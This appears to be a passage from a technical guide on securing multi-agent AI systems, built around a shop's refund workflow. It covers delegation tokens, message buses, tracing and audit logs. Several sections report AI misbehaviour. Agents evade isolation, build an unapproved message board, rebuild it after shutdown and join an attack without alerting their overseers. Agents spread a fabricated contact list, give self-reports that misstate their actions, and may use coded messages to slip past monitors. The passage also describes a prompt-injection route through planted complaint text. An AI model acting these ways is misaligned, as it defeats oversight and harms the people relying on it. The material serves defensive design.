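The payments service can apply the intersection only if it receives information about the customer and the shop's limit. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) specifies a way to send this information. An agent gives the token it received to the authorisation server and gets back a new one for the next service.

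The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, it names only the customer, so the payments service can't detect that an agent is involved. With delegation, it names the customer as the subject and, in a field called "act", the agent as the actor. To request delegation, the agent must send its own token as well as the customer's. Even then, the authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both.

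After two exchanges, the token that reaches the payments service could contain the following, with explanations after the slashes:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",             // server that issued the token
  "aud": "payments-service",       // service that may accept it
  "sub": "customer-318",           // party the request is for
  "exp": 1791331260,               // expiry time
  "scope": "refund:create",        // permitted action
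  "order": "2206",                 // the shop's own field
  "max_cents": 50000,              // the shop's own field
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",       // current actor
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"        // earlier actor
    }
  }
}
```

The actors appear in reverse order, with the most recent on the outside. The payments agent is therefore outermost, and the orchestrator, which received the customer's request and passed it on, is inside. The customer's original token can also contain a "may_act" field that names who may act for the customer, which the server can check before issuing a new token.

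The "act" entries in this chain identify the actors but don't include their limits, so an auditor can't treat the chain as proof that everyone in it had permission. Jones also requires the payments service to base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as history. The payments service therefore can't work out the intersection from the chain. The authorisation server has to do that at each exchange and write the result into the main fields, as it has done here with the order number and the $500 limit. The chain of names would be the same if the server had set the limit at $10,000.

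The tokens also have no lasting connection to each other, so cancelling the customer's original token need not cancel those derived from it.

Two drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 extend the standard, but both are works in progress and the IETF has not adopted either as a standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe and classify actors across different kinds of token, which could help a service distinguish an AI agent from other software. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six sets of rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain of actors. Some sets disclose every actor, while others disclose only a selection or the current one. An earlier version of that draft, hosted by the IETF (2026), mentions systems using MCP and A2A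 and specifies when earlier actors are more than a historical record. With full disclosure, the courier could trace a request through the shop but would also learn how the shop organises its agents.

### Standards still in preparation

These drafts address one part of a larger set of problems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a whitepaper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, sets out what existing standards can do for today's agents and which problems remain for more autonomous ones. It has separate sections on repeated delegation in constantly changing networks of agents and on agents that act for several users. In a later response to a US government request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect of these systems and what developers have built.

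The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a laboratory project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline the plan and ask for comments in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Besides OAuth and OpenID Connect, they are considering SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across systems. They also ask basic questions, such as which details an agent's identity must include and whether that identity should last longer than one task.

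The first phase focuses on agents inside companies and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore help the shop with its own payments agent before it helped with an unfamiliar courier's. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). That text, the description of a talk scheduled for November 2026, still refers to the project as planned. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that controls for multi-agent systems depend on.

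### The ServiceNow case

In 2025 the security firm AppOmni found a version of the confused deputy in Now Assist, the AI platform of the business software company ServiceNow. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) reports that when an administrator published an agent, the platform by default made it discoverable and put it in the same team as other agents, so that they could call on each other. An attacker could plant instructions in text that a harmless agent would read. That agent could then call on a more powerful one to change records or send confidential data outside the company. The AI Agent Index classifies the finding as research into a risk, not as an incident.

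By default, the agents ran with the privileges of the user who had started the interaction. An agent could therefore do no more than its user could, which seems to follow the intersection rule. But the user might have extensive privileges, and the attacker who wrote the planted text was not part of the chain. At the shop, a finance manager with a $10,000 limit might ask an agent to summarise the week's complaints. If one complaint contained instructions and the agent passed them to the payments agent, every token would be genuine and correctly name the manager.

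To prevent this, the intersection has to include the agents' own limits. An agent that summarises complaints needs no authority to cause refunds, so its set of refund permissions is empty, and so is the intersection. The authorisation server would refuse the exchange, whatever the manager's own permissions. This protection can't be applied to the shop's orchestrator, because it has to request refunds. Planted text could still lead it to request a wrong refund, but only within the customer's order and the $500 limit.

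ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The Hacker News lists several precautions, including human supervision of privileged agents and dividing agents into separate teams. Separate teams would remove the route from the complaints agent to the payments agent, but only if someone changes the defaults. Booth and colleagues want their project to track where prompts and data come from, so that a system can consider a text's source before acting on it. The system could then give less weight to an instruction in a stranger's complaint than to one from the manager.

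### Purpose, long chains and shared accounts

Scopes don't include the reason for using a permission. An agent permitted to refund up to $500 on order 2206 can do so whether the customer received broken goods or kept undamaged goods and asked for the money anyway. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as one database, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits because resources can be listed. Tasks are harder to define precisely, and a model may misread a limit written in plain language.

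South and colleagues would therefore enforce limits on resources and treat plain-language instructions as guidance. A model could translate the user's wishes into exact rules, which the user would review before they took effect. South and colleagues acknowledge that users can overlook mistakes in a long list of rules, and that people who see too many approval requests start granting them without reading them. A delegation token may also include a summary of the agent's goal, but the service receiving it must then judge whether a particular request serves that goal. Booth and colleagues leave open, among other questions, how an agent might convey its intent.

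To make up for some of the missing purpose, the shop could require every refund request to include a reference to an approved return and a depot scan, which the payments service can look up. These checks would stop most refunds for goods that customers had kept, but they wouldn't show whether returned goods were broken.

Long chains also make it hard to follow the usual security practice of giving each program only the permissions it needs, because an agent's plan may change while it works. If the permissions are too narrow, the job stops halfway, so developers are tempted to make them too broad. With token exchange, an agent can also request more access than it needs by accident. When it requests one token for several services, Jones treats the request as covering every scope at every service. A request for three services and three scopes therefore covers nine combinations, even if the agent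 needs only three. Some of the other six may be meaningless, but the shop can avoid them all by issuing a separate token for each service.

Limits must also keep their meaning when they are translated between systems. In an example from South and colleagues, a project management agent describes a user's restrictions in plain English to an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies with exact terms, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, which the user or the first agent approves. This works for one handover if the reviewer understands the terms, but the first agent's approval is weaker than the user's because that agent may have misunderstood the restrictions. If each handover preserved a limit correctly 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, five handovers would preserve it only about 90% of the time. When the next agent belongs to another company, the user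 depends on that company to enforce the agreed limits.

The third problem arises even in a short chain. Companies often let a program log in through a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a person. If every request uses the same account, the receiving service can't distinguish one customer's requests from another's.

| How the agent logs in | What the payments service can see | What it can't see |
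|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account | The customer, and which agent acted if several share the account |
| Impersonation | The customer | Every agent |
| Delegation | The customer and the current agent, plus earlier agents if the server lists them | What each earlier agent was allowed to do |

With a shared account, the payments service doesn't have *C*, so it can't compute the intersection, however carefully the shop has defined the other sets. New protocols are designed to supply the missing name. One of them, x401 from the company Proof, lets an online service request proof of who authorised an agent's actions, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. But many older systems accept only one login per business, and the shop's bank has no record of the shop's customers in any case.

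The shop can keep its single bank account and still check each customer's authority. Its payments service would accept only delegation tokens, check each request against the order and amount in its token, and then pay through the shared account. It would store the names from the token next to the bank's reference number, so staff could match each payment to a customer and an agent. The agents must not have the bank login, because an agent with the login could pay up to $10,000 without presenting a token.

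## Message buses, and communication outside them

In the simplest design, the orchestrator calls the payments agent directly with the refund request and waits for an answer, so it needs the agent's address and both have to be running. Many architectures put a message bus between them instead. The sender gives its message to the bus and carries on with other work, and the bus delivers the message when a receiver is ready.

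A message bus is attractive partly because it needs fewer connections. Twenty agents that call each other directly need up to 190 connections, but only 20 if each connects to a bus. A twenty-first agent then adds one connection instead of up to twenty. Microsoft's *Message-Driven Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a bus can hold messages during busy periods and preserve them while an agent is down. But somebody has to run the bus, and messages may be delayed. A bus also doesn't limit which agents can influence each other. If all twenty read and write to the same channel, all 190 pairs can still affect each other, without anyone having approved each pair individually.

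### Queues, topics, logs and blackboards

"Message bus" covers several kinds of channel, which differ in who receives a message and how long it lasts.

| Channel | Who receives a message | What remains afterwards | Use at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | The one agent that the sender calls | Nothing, unless one side keeps a record | The orchestrator asks the orders agent for a price |
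| Queue | One receiver, even if several are waiting | Nothing, once the receiver has confirmed it | Three copies of the payments agent share the refund requests |
| Publish-subscribe topic | Every subscriber gets a copy | Usually nothing | "Parcel arrived" reaches the payments agent and the loyalty agent |
| Durable event log | Any reader with access, now or later | All messages, in order, for as long as the operator keeps them | A new fraud agent reads last month's refunds |
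| Blackboard (shared workspace) | Any agent that looks | The current contents, which agents may be able to overwrite | Agents add their findings to a shared case file |

Choosing the wrong channel can be expensive. If the orchestrator published the $480 refund to a topic and the three copies of the payments agent each subscribed, all three could pay, and the customer would receive $1,440. With a durable log, a new payments agent that starts reading at the beginning will find all the old refund requests and need a way to tell them from new ones.

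### How one refund becomes two

With a queue, the refund goes through six steps.

1. The orchestrator publishes a request with the order number, the amount and a refund reference. It adds a correlation ID so that it can match the reply to the request.
2. The broker, which is the software that runs the queue, stores the request and confirms this to the orchestrator.
3. The broker gives the request to one copy of the payments agent and hides it from the other copies for a set time.
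4. The payments agent pays the refund.
5. The payments agent acknowledges the request, and the broker deletes it.
6. The payments agent publishes the result to a reply queue, where the orchestrator collects it.

If the payments agent crashes between steps 4 and 5, the broker never receives the acknowledgement. It has no record of whether the crash came before or after the payment, so when the set time runs out it gives the request to another copy, and the customer receives $960. Engineers call this at-least-once delivery. A request can also be duplicated without a crash. Language models can be slow, and if the first copy takes longer than the set time, a second copy starts on the same request while the first is still working. The orchestrator may also publish the request twice if the confirmation in step 2 is lost.

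The alternative is at-most-once delivery, in which the broker hands the request to the agent and immediately deletes its own copy. The broker then can't cause a double payment, but if the agent crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing and no component tries again.

Delegation tokens don't prevent the duplicate refund, because both requests are for $480 on the customer's own order, within every limit, and carry the same valid token. Microsoft's remedy is to make the receiver idempotent. The payments service can use the refund reference to recognize a repeated request, as it does for a repeated MCP call, but the orchestrator has to create the reference once, before it first publishes the request. If a model writes a new reference for each attempt, the payments service will treat the attempts as unrelated refunds.

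The service also has to record the reference and the payment together. If it records the reference first and then crashes, it will refuse the retry and the customer will never get the money. If it pays first and crashes before recording the reference, it can pay again. The shop can't update its own database and the bank's in a single transaction, so it is safest to send the reference to the bank, provided the bank refuses duplicates.

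*LogAct*, a design from Meta (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about crashes. After a restart, the component that carries out actions never repeats its last action automatically. It reports the restart, a model proposes ways to find out what had already happened, and those proposals go through the same checks as any other action. For a refund, this would mean looking up the first payment before sending another.

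A late message can undo a newer decision. Suppose a staff member approves a refund at 10:00, learns that the returned parcel was empty, and withdraws the approval at 10:05. The approval failed on its first delivery, and the broker tries again at 10:06. A payments agent that acts on whichever message arrived last will now treat the refund as approved. Microsoft warns against inferring order from arrival times and suggests sequence numbers, or a separate ordered stream for each key, such as an order number. With sequence numbers, an agent that has processed the withdrawal (message 2) ignores the approval (message 1) when it arrives. Sequence numbers don't help if the agent receives the approval on time and pays before the withdrawal arrives, so the payments service should look up the current status of the return immediately before paying. A short expiry time on the token also limits how late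 a request can take effect.

Messages that fail repeatedly go to a dead-letter queue, where staff can inspect and resend them. By then the shop may have refunded the customer another way, under a different reference, so the duplicate check would miss the second refund.

### Rights to publish and subscribe

When the orchestrator calls the payments agent directly, the payments agent can check who is calling. On a bus, both agents connect only to the broker, and neither needs any information about the other. The shop therefore has to decide who may publish and subscribe to each channel. An agent that may publish to the refund queue can in effect instruct the payments agent, and one that may subscribe to a topic about refunds can see which customers got money back, and how much.

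These permissions can come to allow more without anyone editing them. Suppose the courier's agent may publish to the "parcel arrived" topic, and only a reporting agent subscribes. A developer then subscribes the payments agent, with a rule that refunds approved returns when the parcel arrives. The courier's agent can now trigger refunds, although its permissions haven't changed. Whoever approves a subscription should check who can publish to the topic as well as what the new subscriber will be able to read.

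A broker also normally checks only whether an agent may use a channel, and leaves the receiver to check the message's contents. An agent that may request a refund of $480 can therefore request $4,800 through the same queue. The payments service still needs the delegation token, which has to travel inside the message. If the request were published to a topic, every subscriber would receive the token and might be able to use it until it expired, so refund requests belong in a queue that only the payments agent can read.

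### How false content spreads

An agent with permission to publish can publish something false, and other agents may repeat it without recognising that it is false. Harmful content can also spread this way. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites the 2024 Agent Smith experiments, in which harmful behaviour spread among agents that interacted in random pairs. Other experiments in 2024 found that some prompts could copy themselves along a chain of agents.

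A more recent study, *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested how ordinary errors spread in six widely used frameworks. It planted one false statement, an outdated notice about moving a data source, in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in systems with a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. The notice was plausible, and models tend to trust their own instructions, so an error that an agent reads elsewhere may spread less.

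How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that began with that agent reached 100% of the agents. An error that began with a worker reached 15.9% of them in one framework and 9.7% in the other. A message-bus topic that all agents read gives every publisher a reach similar to the central agent's.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the false claim in round *t*. Let *β* be the probability that one message from an agent that relies on the claim convinces a receiver, and *δ* the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round. Then

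*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))]

where the product runs over the agents *j* whose messages reach agent *i*. The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. While few agents hold the claim, it tends to grow if

*βρ* > *δ*

Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how densely the agents are connected. It is 19 when each of twenty agents receives messages from all the others, and 1 when they form a ring in which each receives messages from only one other agent.

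For a decentralised system, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. If those values held for twenty agents on one shared topic, *βρ* would be about 7, or 280 times *δ*. In the ring it would still be 15 times *δ*. On these numbers, cutting subscriptions would slow the spread but wouldn't stop it unless the agents also became much better at dropping false claims. The estimates come from a single planted notice, so the exact ratios mean little. The test also fails to flag a strictly one-way chain, where *ρ* is zero but an error can still pass from each agent to the next.

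Deliberate lies do even more damage than this suggests. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents, each of which saw only part of a story about characters moving an object. Together, the agents had enough information to work out where the object ended up. Across 360 runs with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, honest groups reached a correct majority 72.5% of the time. When one agent that had seen the last move lied about it, the other four reached a correct majority in only 14.2% of runs. About half of the failures ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended without agreement. The Grok groups did best when everyone was honest and worst with a liar present, so good results in ordinary tests are little assurance that a group can cope with a liar.

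Yan and colleagues set the models to reason very little or not at all, and the liar was a key witness. Agents that reasoned more, or had another source for the same fact, might have done better. The most worrying result for a bus operator is that the false statement kept spreading through the honest agents after the liar left. Cancelling an agent's right to publish leaves its earlier claims in other agents' memories, and in the log if the bus keeps one. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how honest agents can reinforce a false belief by republishing what they remember, because their posts become further evidence for it.

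In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, adding observers who had seen none of the moves reduced false agreement but didn't help the groups find the truth. Xie and colleagues instead put a filter on the message path. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Matching claims go through, contradictory ones go back to the sender, and the filter either verifies the rest or marks them as uncertain. Xie and colleagues report that this kept the error out of the final state in at least 89% of runs. A bus is a convenient place for such a filter. But if the filter confirms a false claim, it could send later corrections back as contradictions.

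### A log as the only route to action

Several designs from 2026 go further by preventing agents from acting directly. An agent writes a proposed action to a log, and software outside the model decides whether to carry it out.

LogAct divides an agent into four components, and the log restricts which types of entry each may write.

| Component | What it may write | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
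| Driver, which calls the model | Proposed actions | Incoming mail, results and refusals |
| Voters | Votes | Proposed actions |
| Decider | Approval or refusal | Votes |
| Executor | Results | Approvals |

If the driver proposed a $4,800 refund, a voter with a $500 limit would vote against it, the decider would write a refusal, and the executor would have nothing to carry out. The executor can't approve its own actions because it isn't allowed to write votes. A stranger can still influence what the agent proposes, because anyone outside may send it mail, which can start it working at once. Only administrators can change the voting rules.

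Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material agents read. An older model, from 2024, followed the planted instructions in 48.2% of attacks. A voter with fixed rules cut this to 1.4%, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that completion of ordinary tasks fell from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the fixed rules, brought completion back to 78.4% without letting more attacks succeed. The average task took 12.2 seconds instead of 6.7.

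The 1.4% is probably too favorable, because the team had a model write the rules after looking at the older model's runs on this benchmark. A newer model resisted every attack without any voters and completed 91.8% of the tasks, though its training data may have included the benchmark. With current models, the case for LogAct therefore depends less on these scores than on the fact that it records each proposal before anything happens.

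Similar designs differ in how much they leave to the model. In *ESAA*, dos Santos Filho (2026) describes a system in which agents working on software can only submit proposals in a fixed format, and ordinary code validates them, logs them and changes the files. He reports two projects that finished successfully, one with four agents working at once, but no comparison with a system that lacked the log. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime that stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system with no orchestrator, in which agents consist of rules that react to new log entries by writing further ones.

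All of this depends on the agent having no other way to act, such as its own bank login. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that an approved action could alter the executor so that it misreports later results. The log would then still list the approvals correctly but misstate what happened, and someone would have to compare it with the bank's records to notice.

### Does a bus make communication visible?

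A company might adopt a message bus to supervise its agents. If the agents communicate through one piece of infrastructure, staff can watch them there instead of collecting records from 190 separate connections. But staff will see what the agents tell each other only if the agents use no other channel, the record shows the true senders, and the messages mean what they appear to mean.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson explained why it is hard to rule out other channels. He asked how to run an untrusted program without letting it pass its user's data to anyone else. The program could write the data to a file that others read later, hide it in the bill it sends to the user, or vary how heavily it uses the machine in a pattern that another program can measure. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because nobody had intended it to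 carry information.

Agents can open such a channel without trying to hide anything. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with its name in the shared file system, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. The false belief spread through the file without any message, so a monitor that watched only messages would have missed it.

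The most serious known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. They were "intended to operate in isolation", according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators found no agent that had alerted OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* reports that the board was on infrastructure shared across the company. OpenAI shut it down on July 4, but the agents had rebuilt it by July 8.

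A perfect monitor on an approved bus would have recorded none of those messages. Closing the channel didn't help for long, because the agents could make another. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls relying on securing test environments alone a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She expects agents to get better at finding holes, and wants developers to work on why models cheat. Her view is reasonable for this incident, because the agents had a strong incentive to communicate. The shop's loyalty agent has much less reason to look for a hidden channel, though it could still pick up a false belief from a shared folder.

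Staff need to know who sent each message on the bus. A broker can require each agent to log in and can stamp the verified name on every message, so that no agent can pose as another. This fails if several agents share an account, as they often do. Even a correct name identifies only the last agent to pass on a claim. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, honest agents repeated the liar's statement, and each of those messages would have passed any check on its sender. Staff could find the origin of a claim only if the agents or a filter recorded where each claim came from.

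Messages may also contain information that a reader can't see. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring can itself pressure agents to communicate in code, if the monitor's limits conflict with their objectives. They suggest rewording messages before delivery, which breaks many codes but not all. They also suggest replacing free text with fixed fields, which leave less room for codes and can reveal missing details. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney in one plausible sentence, and the booking agent fills the gaps with the wrong departure airport and a business-class fare. A form with an empty field for the airport would have made the booking agent ask.

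**Even a complete record is useful only if someone can read it.** One person spending a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI incident would need almost 1,170 hours. The three outside investigators had six days. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected one. The shop's bus carries far less traffic, and staff could reasonably read every message that leads to a payment.

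A message bus makes it easier to supervise agents that have no reason and little opportunity to bypass it. When capable agents are under pressure to succeed, the bus shows only the communication they didn't try to hide, so light traffic on it is weak evidence that they are working separately.

### Separate storage and its cost

The company can at least close the side channels it knows about. The basic measure is to give each agent its own folders, memory and temporary files, and to make whatever they share read-only, so that one agent can't write where another will read. For example, the shop's agents could all read the product catalogue, while only staff could edit it. Usage statistics need the same care, because an agent can change them just by opening a file. Reid and colleagues also recommend a separate context window for each task and each principal, mainly for privacy. They cite a study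 in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising meetings between several parties, despite explicit instructions not to.

Isolating agents slows their work, because they can't share what they learn. Balakrishnan and colleagues had six agents add type annotations to a large body of Python code. In one setup, the agents could only send each other messages, for instance to claim files. In the other, a supervisor agent also read all their logs and passed on useful findings, such as how to get the build tools working. The supervised group did 17% more work in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens. Both groups could communicate, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of full isolation, but agents that can't communicate at all would presumably repeat even more of each other's work.

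A possible compromise is for workers to keep separate storage and share findings only through the supervisor, a route that staff can inspect. This puts the supervisor in a central position, and in the tests by Xie and colleagues, an error from that position reached every agent. Staff should therefore check what the supervisor passes on more carefully than what any single worker writes.

Engadget reports that OpenAI also slowed its research to upgrade security, and greatly expanded its monitoring of agents. Few businesses would accept such measures for a customer-service system, and most don't need to separate every agent from all the others.

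The shop could start with the payments agent. It would take requests only from its queue and order details only from the shop's database, and it would have no access to the folders the other agents share. The other agents could keep sharing files, at the risk of occasionally wasting an afternoon on a list that doesn't exist. To test the separation, staff can have each of the other agents write a harmless marker everywhere it can, then search for the markers from the payments agent's account. This will find a forgotten shared folder, but not covert channels of the kind Lampson described.

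## Logs and traces: reconstructing what happened

Suppose that, despite the separate storage, $4,800 has left the shop's account for a $480 order. Somebody has to work out why from whatever the system recorded. Engineers tend to call all such records "logs", though there are several kinds.

Strictly speaking, a log is a list of timestamped events, with entries such as "12:00:07, payments service, refund of $4,800 accepted". A trace links the steps of one task, so a reader can follow the refund back to the orchestrator's request and then to the customer's message. Provenance is the history of a piece of data. In this example, it shows that the figure 480 came from the order database, while 4,800 first appeared in text the orchestrator wrote.

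An audit trail is a record for someone entitled to check it, such as an accountant or a regulator. A debugging log can serve as an audit trail, but not if the developers who use it can delete it. For complex workflows, Microsoft suggests event sourcing. The system stores every change as an event and can replay the events later, so an auditor can see the history as well as the outcome.

### Building the refund's trace

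The simplest way to connect the steps of a task is a correlation ID. The orchestrator creates one when the task starts, and every component copies it onto every message. Staff can then find all the log entries for the refund by searching for its ID. They still have to guess which step caused which, because clocks on different machines are out of sync and some steps run in parallel.

A trace gives each step its own ID and records the ID of its parent, the step that started it. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, specifies how to pass these IDs along.

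1. The customer's message arrives. The orchestrator's software creates a random trace ID and opens a span, which is the record of one step with its start and end times. Call this span a1.
2. The orchestrator calls the orders agent. Its software opens span b2, with a1 as the parent, and adds a header to the request.
3. The orders agent's software reads the header, keeps the trace ID, and opens span c3 for its database lookup, with b2 as the parent.
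4. The orchestrator calls the courier's agent (d4) and then the payments agent (e5). The payments agent calls the refund tool (f6), and the payments service records the payment (g7).
5. The shop's components send their finished spans to a shared store, which uses the parent IDs to put them in order.

The header in step 2 could look like this:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e9a40b3d25f6888e1c07d4a926b35-b2f60c1793ad5e48-01
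```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole refund, and the 16 after that identify the sender's current span, so they change at every hop from one component to the next. The last two digits include a flag that indicates whether the sender may have recorded the step. The finished trace looks like this, with the component that recorded each span in brackets:

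```
a1  invoke_workflow refund            (orchestrator)
    b2  invoke_agent orders-agent     (orchestrator)
        c3  execute_tool find_order   (orders agent)
    d4  invoke_agent courier-agent    (orchestrator)
    e5  invoke_agent payments-agent   (orchestrator)
        f6  execute_tool refund       (payments agent)
            g7  payment               (payments service)
```

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises having the calling agent record the "invoke_agent" span and the called agent record its own model and tool calls. That way, the handover is recorded even if the called agent records nothing.

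For a call to an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* strictly require only the operation type and model provider. Software should also record the agent's name, ID and version when it has them. Message text is opt-in. With the default settings, the shop's trace would therefore show which agent the orchestrator called and how long each call took, but it might contain neither 480 nor 4,800. To record the refund amount, the shop has to turn on message content or add the amount as a custom field.

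The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on August 21 they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Field names have changed too; according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software to keep sending the old names by default, so two of the shop's agents may report the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss the other.

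### Where the trace breaks

The trace has only one line for the courier's agent, in which the orchestrator recorded its question about the parcel and the answer, "arrived". It doesn't show what the agent did between the two.

The courier may have its own detailed trace, but W3C Trace Context allows a service at the entrance to a private network to discard incoming IDs and start a new trace to guard against abuse by outsiders. Even if the courier keeps the shop's trace ID, it will send its spans to its own store. The shop can save the A2A task ID in span d4 so the courier's staff can look up the matching records if the arrival turns out to be false. This works only while the courier keeps the records and is willing to search them.

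Trace links can also break within the shop's own systems. On a message bus, each message has to carry the trace header, and Microsoft warns that tracing must also cover retries and dead-letter handling. If an employee resends a failed refund by hand and the new message lacks the header, the second refund starts a new trace, and a duplicate payment would look like two unrelated tasks.

Small losses add up over a long task. If each hop keeps the link 98% of the time, and the hops fail independently, the chance that a ten-hop task is fully linked is

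0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Almost one task in five would have a gap. To reduce that to one in a hundred, each hop would have to keep the link about 99.9% of the time. In practice, the failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the courier always drops the link and every other component always keeps it, no refund that involves the courier is fully linked, but the shop knows where to look for the gap.

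### Hash chains

A person who caused the $4,800 payment, or an intruder, might want to edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes visible, because a hash (the short code computed from a text) changes whenever the text does. Each entry *e*ᵢ in the log gets a hash computed from the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. Suppose entry 1 is "orders agent returned 480", entry 2 is "orchestrator requested 4,800" and entry 3 is "payments service paid 4,800". If someone later changes entry 2 to "orchestrator requested 480", its recomputed hash no longer matches the recorded one. The hashes of entry 3 and every later entry also fail to match, because each hash is computed from the one before it.

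Someone who controls the whole log can quickly recompute all the hashes. The shop therefore has to deposit the latest hash regularly somewhere that person can't reach, for example with its accountant. The Agent Name Service proposal includes the same precaution for its registration log. If the shop deposits a hash every hour, somebody could still rewrite or delete up to an hour of entries without detection.

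A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when it was written. If the payments agent writes "manager approved $4,800" and no manager did, the chain will preserve the false entry. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. A tamper-evident log may even mislead readers who assume the mathematical guarantee means the entries are true.

### Who wrote the record

The source of each log entry therefore matters. An agent can write its own account of its work, such as "I confirmed the amount with the orders agent and issued the refund." This is easy to read and gives a reason for the payment, but a language model generated the sentence and may not have confirmed anything. Cemri and colleagues found such mismatches between reasoning and action in the traces they studied.

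Alternatively, software around the agent can record the messages it handles. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed software between the agents and their models. It captured every request and response, and the tool calls that followed, without changing the agents. The shop's gateway and payments service can do much the same. Their records will show that a request for $4,800 arrived at 12:00:07 under a certain login, but not why the agent sent it.

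Infrastructure records omit anything that bypasses the infrastructure, and they don't show which agent acted if several share a login. The recording code also isn't always isolated from the agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions cover agents that run in the same process as their caller, and the code that records them often runs there too. An agent that can execute arbitrary code in that process might be able to disable the recording or feed it false data.

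For the refund, the most reliable records are those of the payments service and the bank, because the agents can't alter them. If both show $4,800 and the agent's account says $480, staff should trust the bank's figure. They should still keep the agent's account, since it may contain leads. If it mentions a manager's approval, for example, staff can check whether the approval exists.

### Do complete logs make agents accountable?

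Logs can be enough for accountability only if they record every step, the records are true, an investigator can find the step that caused the harm, and that step leads to someone who can answer for it.

Many logs do not record every step. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from an earlier collection whose logs recorded what the agents wrote but not the instructions and context they had received. They concluded that a developer could not reliably determine the cause in at least 21% of these cases. Agents can also influence one another without sending a recorded message, for example through a shared file. At OpenAI in July, they did so through a message board that nobody had approved.

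Many companies also record only a sample of their traces to save money. If the shop keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it won't have the trace of the $4,800 refund. Companies usually decide whether to keep a trace when it starts, before anyone could know that it will contain an unusual refund. The shop could instead decide after each trace ends and keep every one that contains a payment.

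The shop can be quite confident in the recorded amounts and times if the payments service wrote them, but much less confident in the stated reasons. Researchers have directly tested whether a reader can find the cause.

### How often anyone finds the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. All but one came from a program that assembles a team of agents for each question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system with much longer logs. Three experts identified the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

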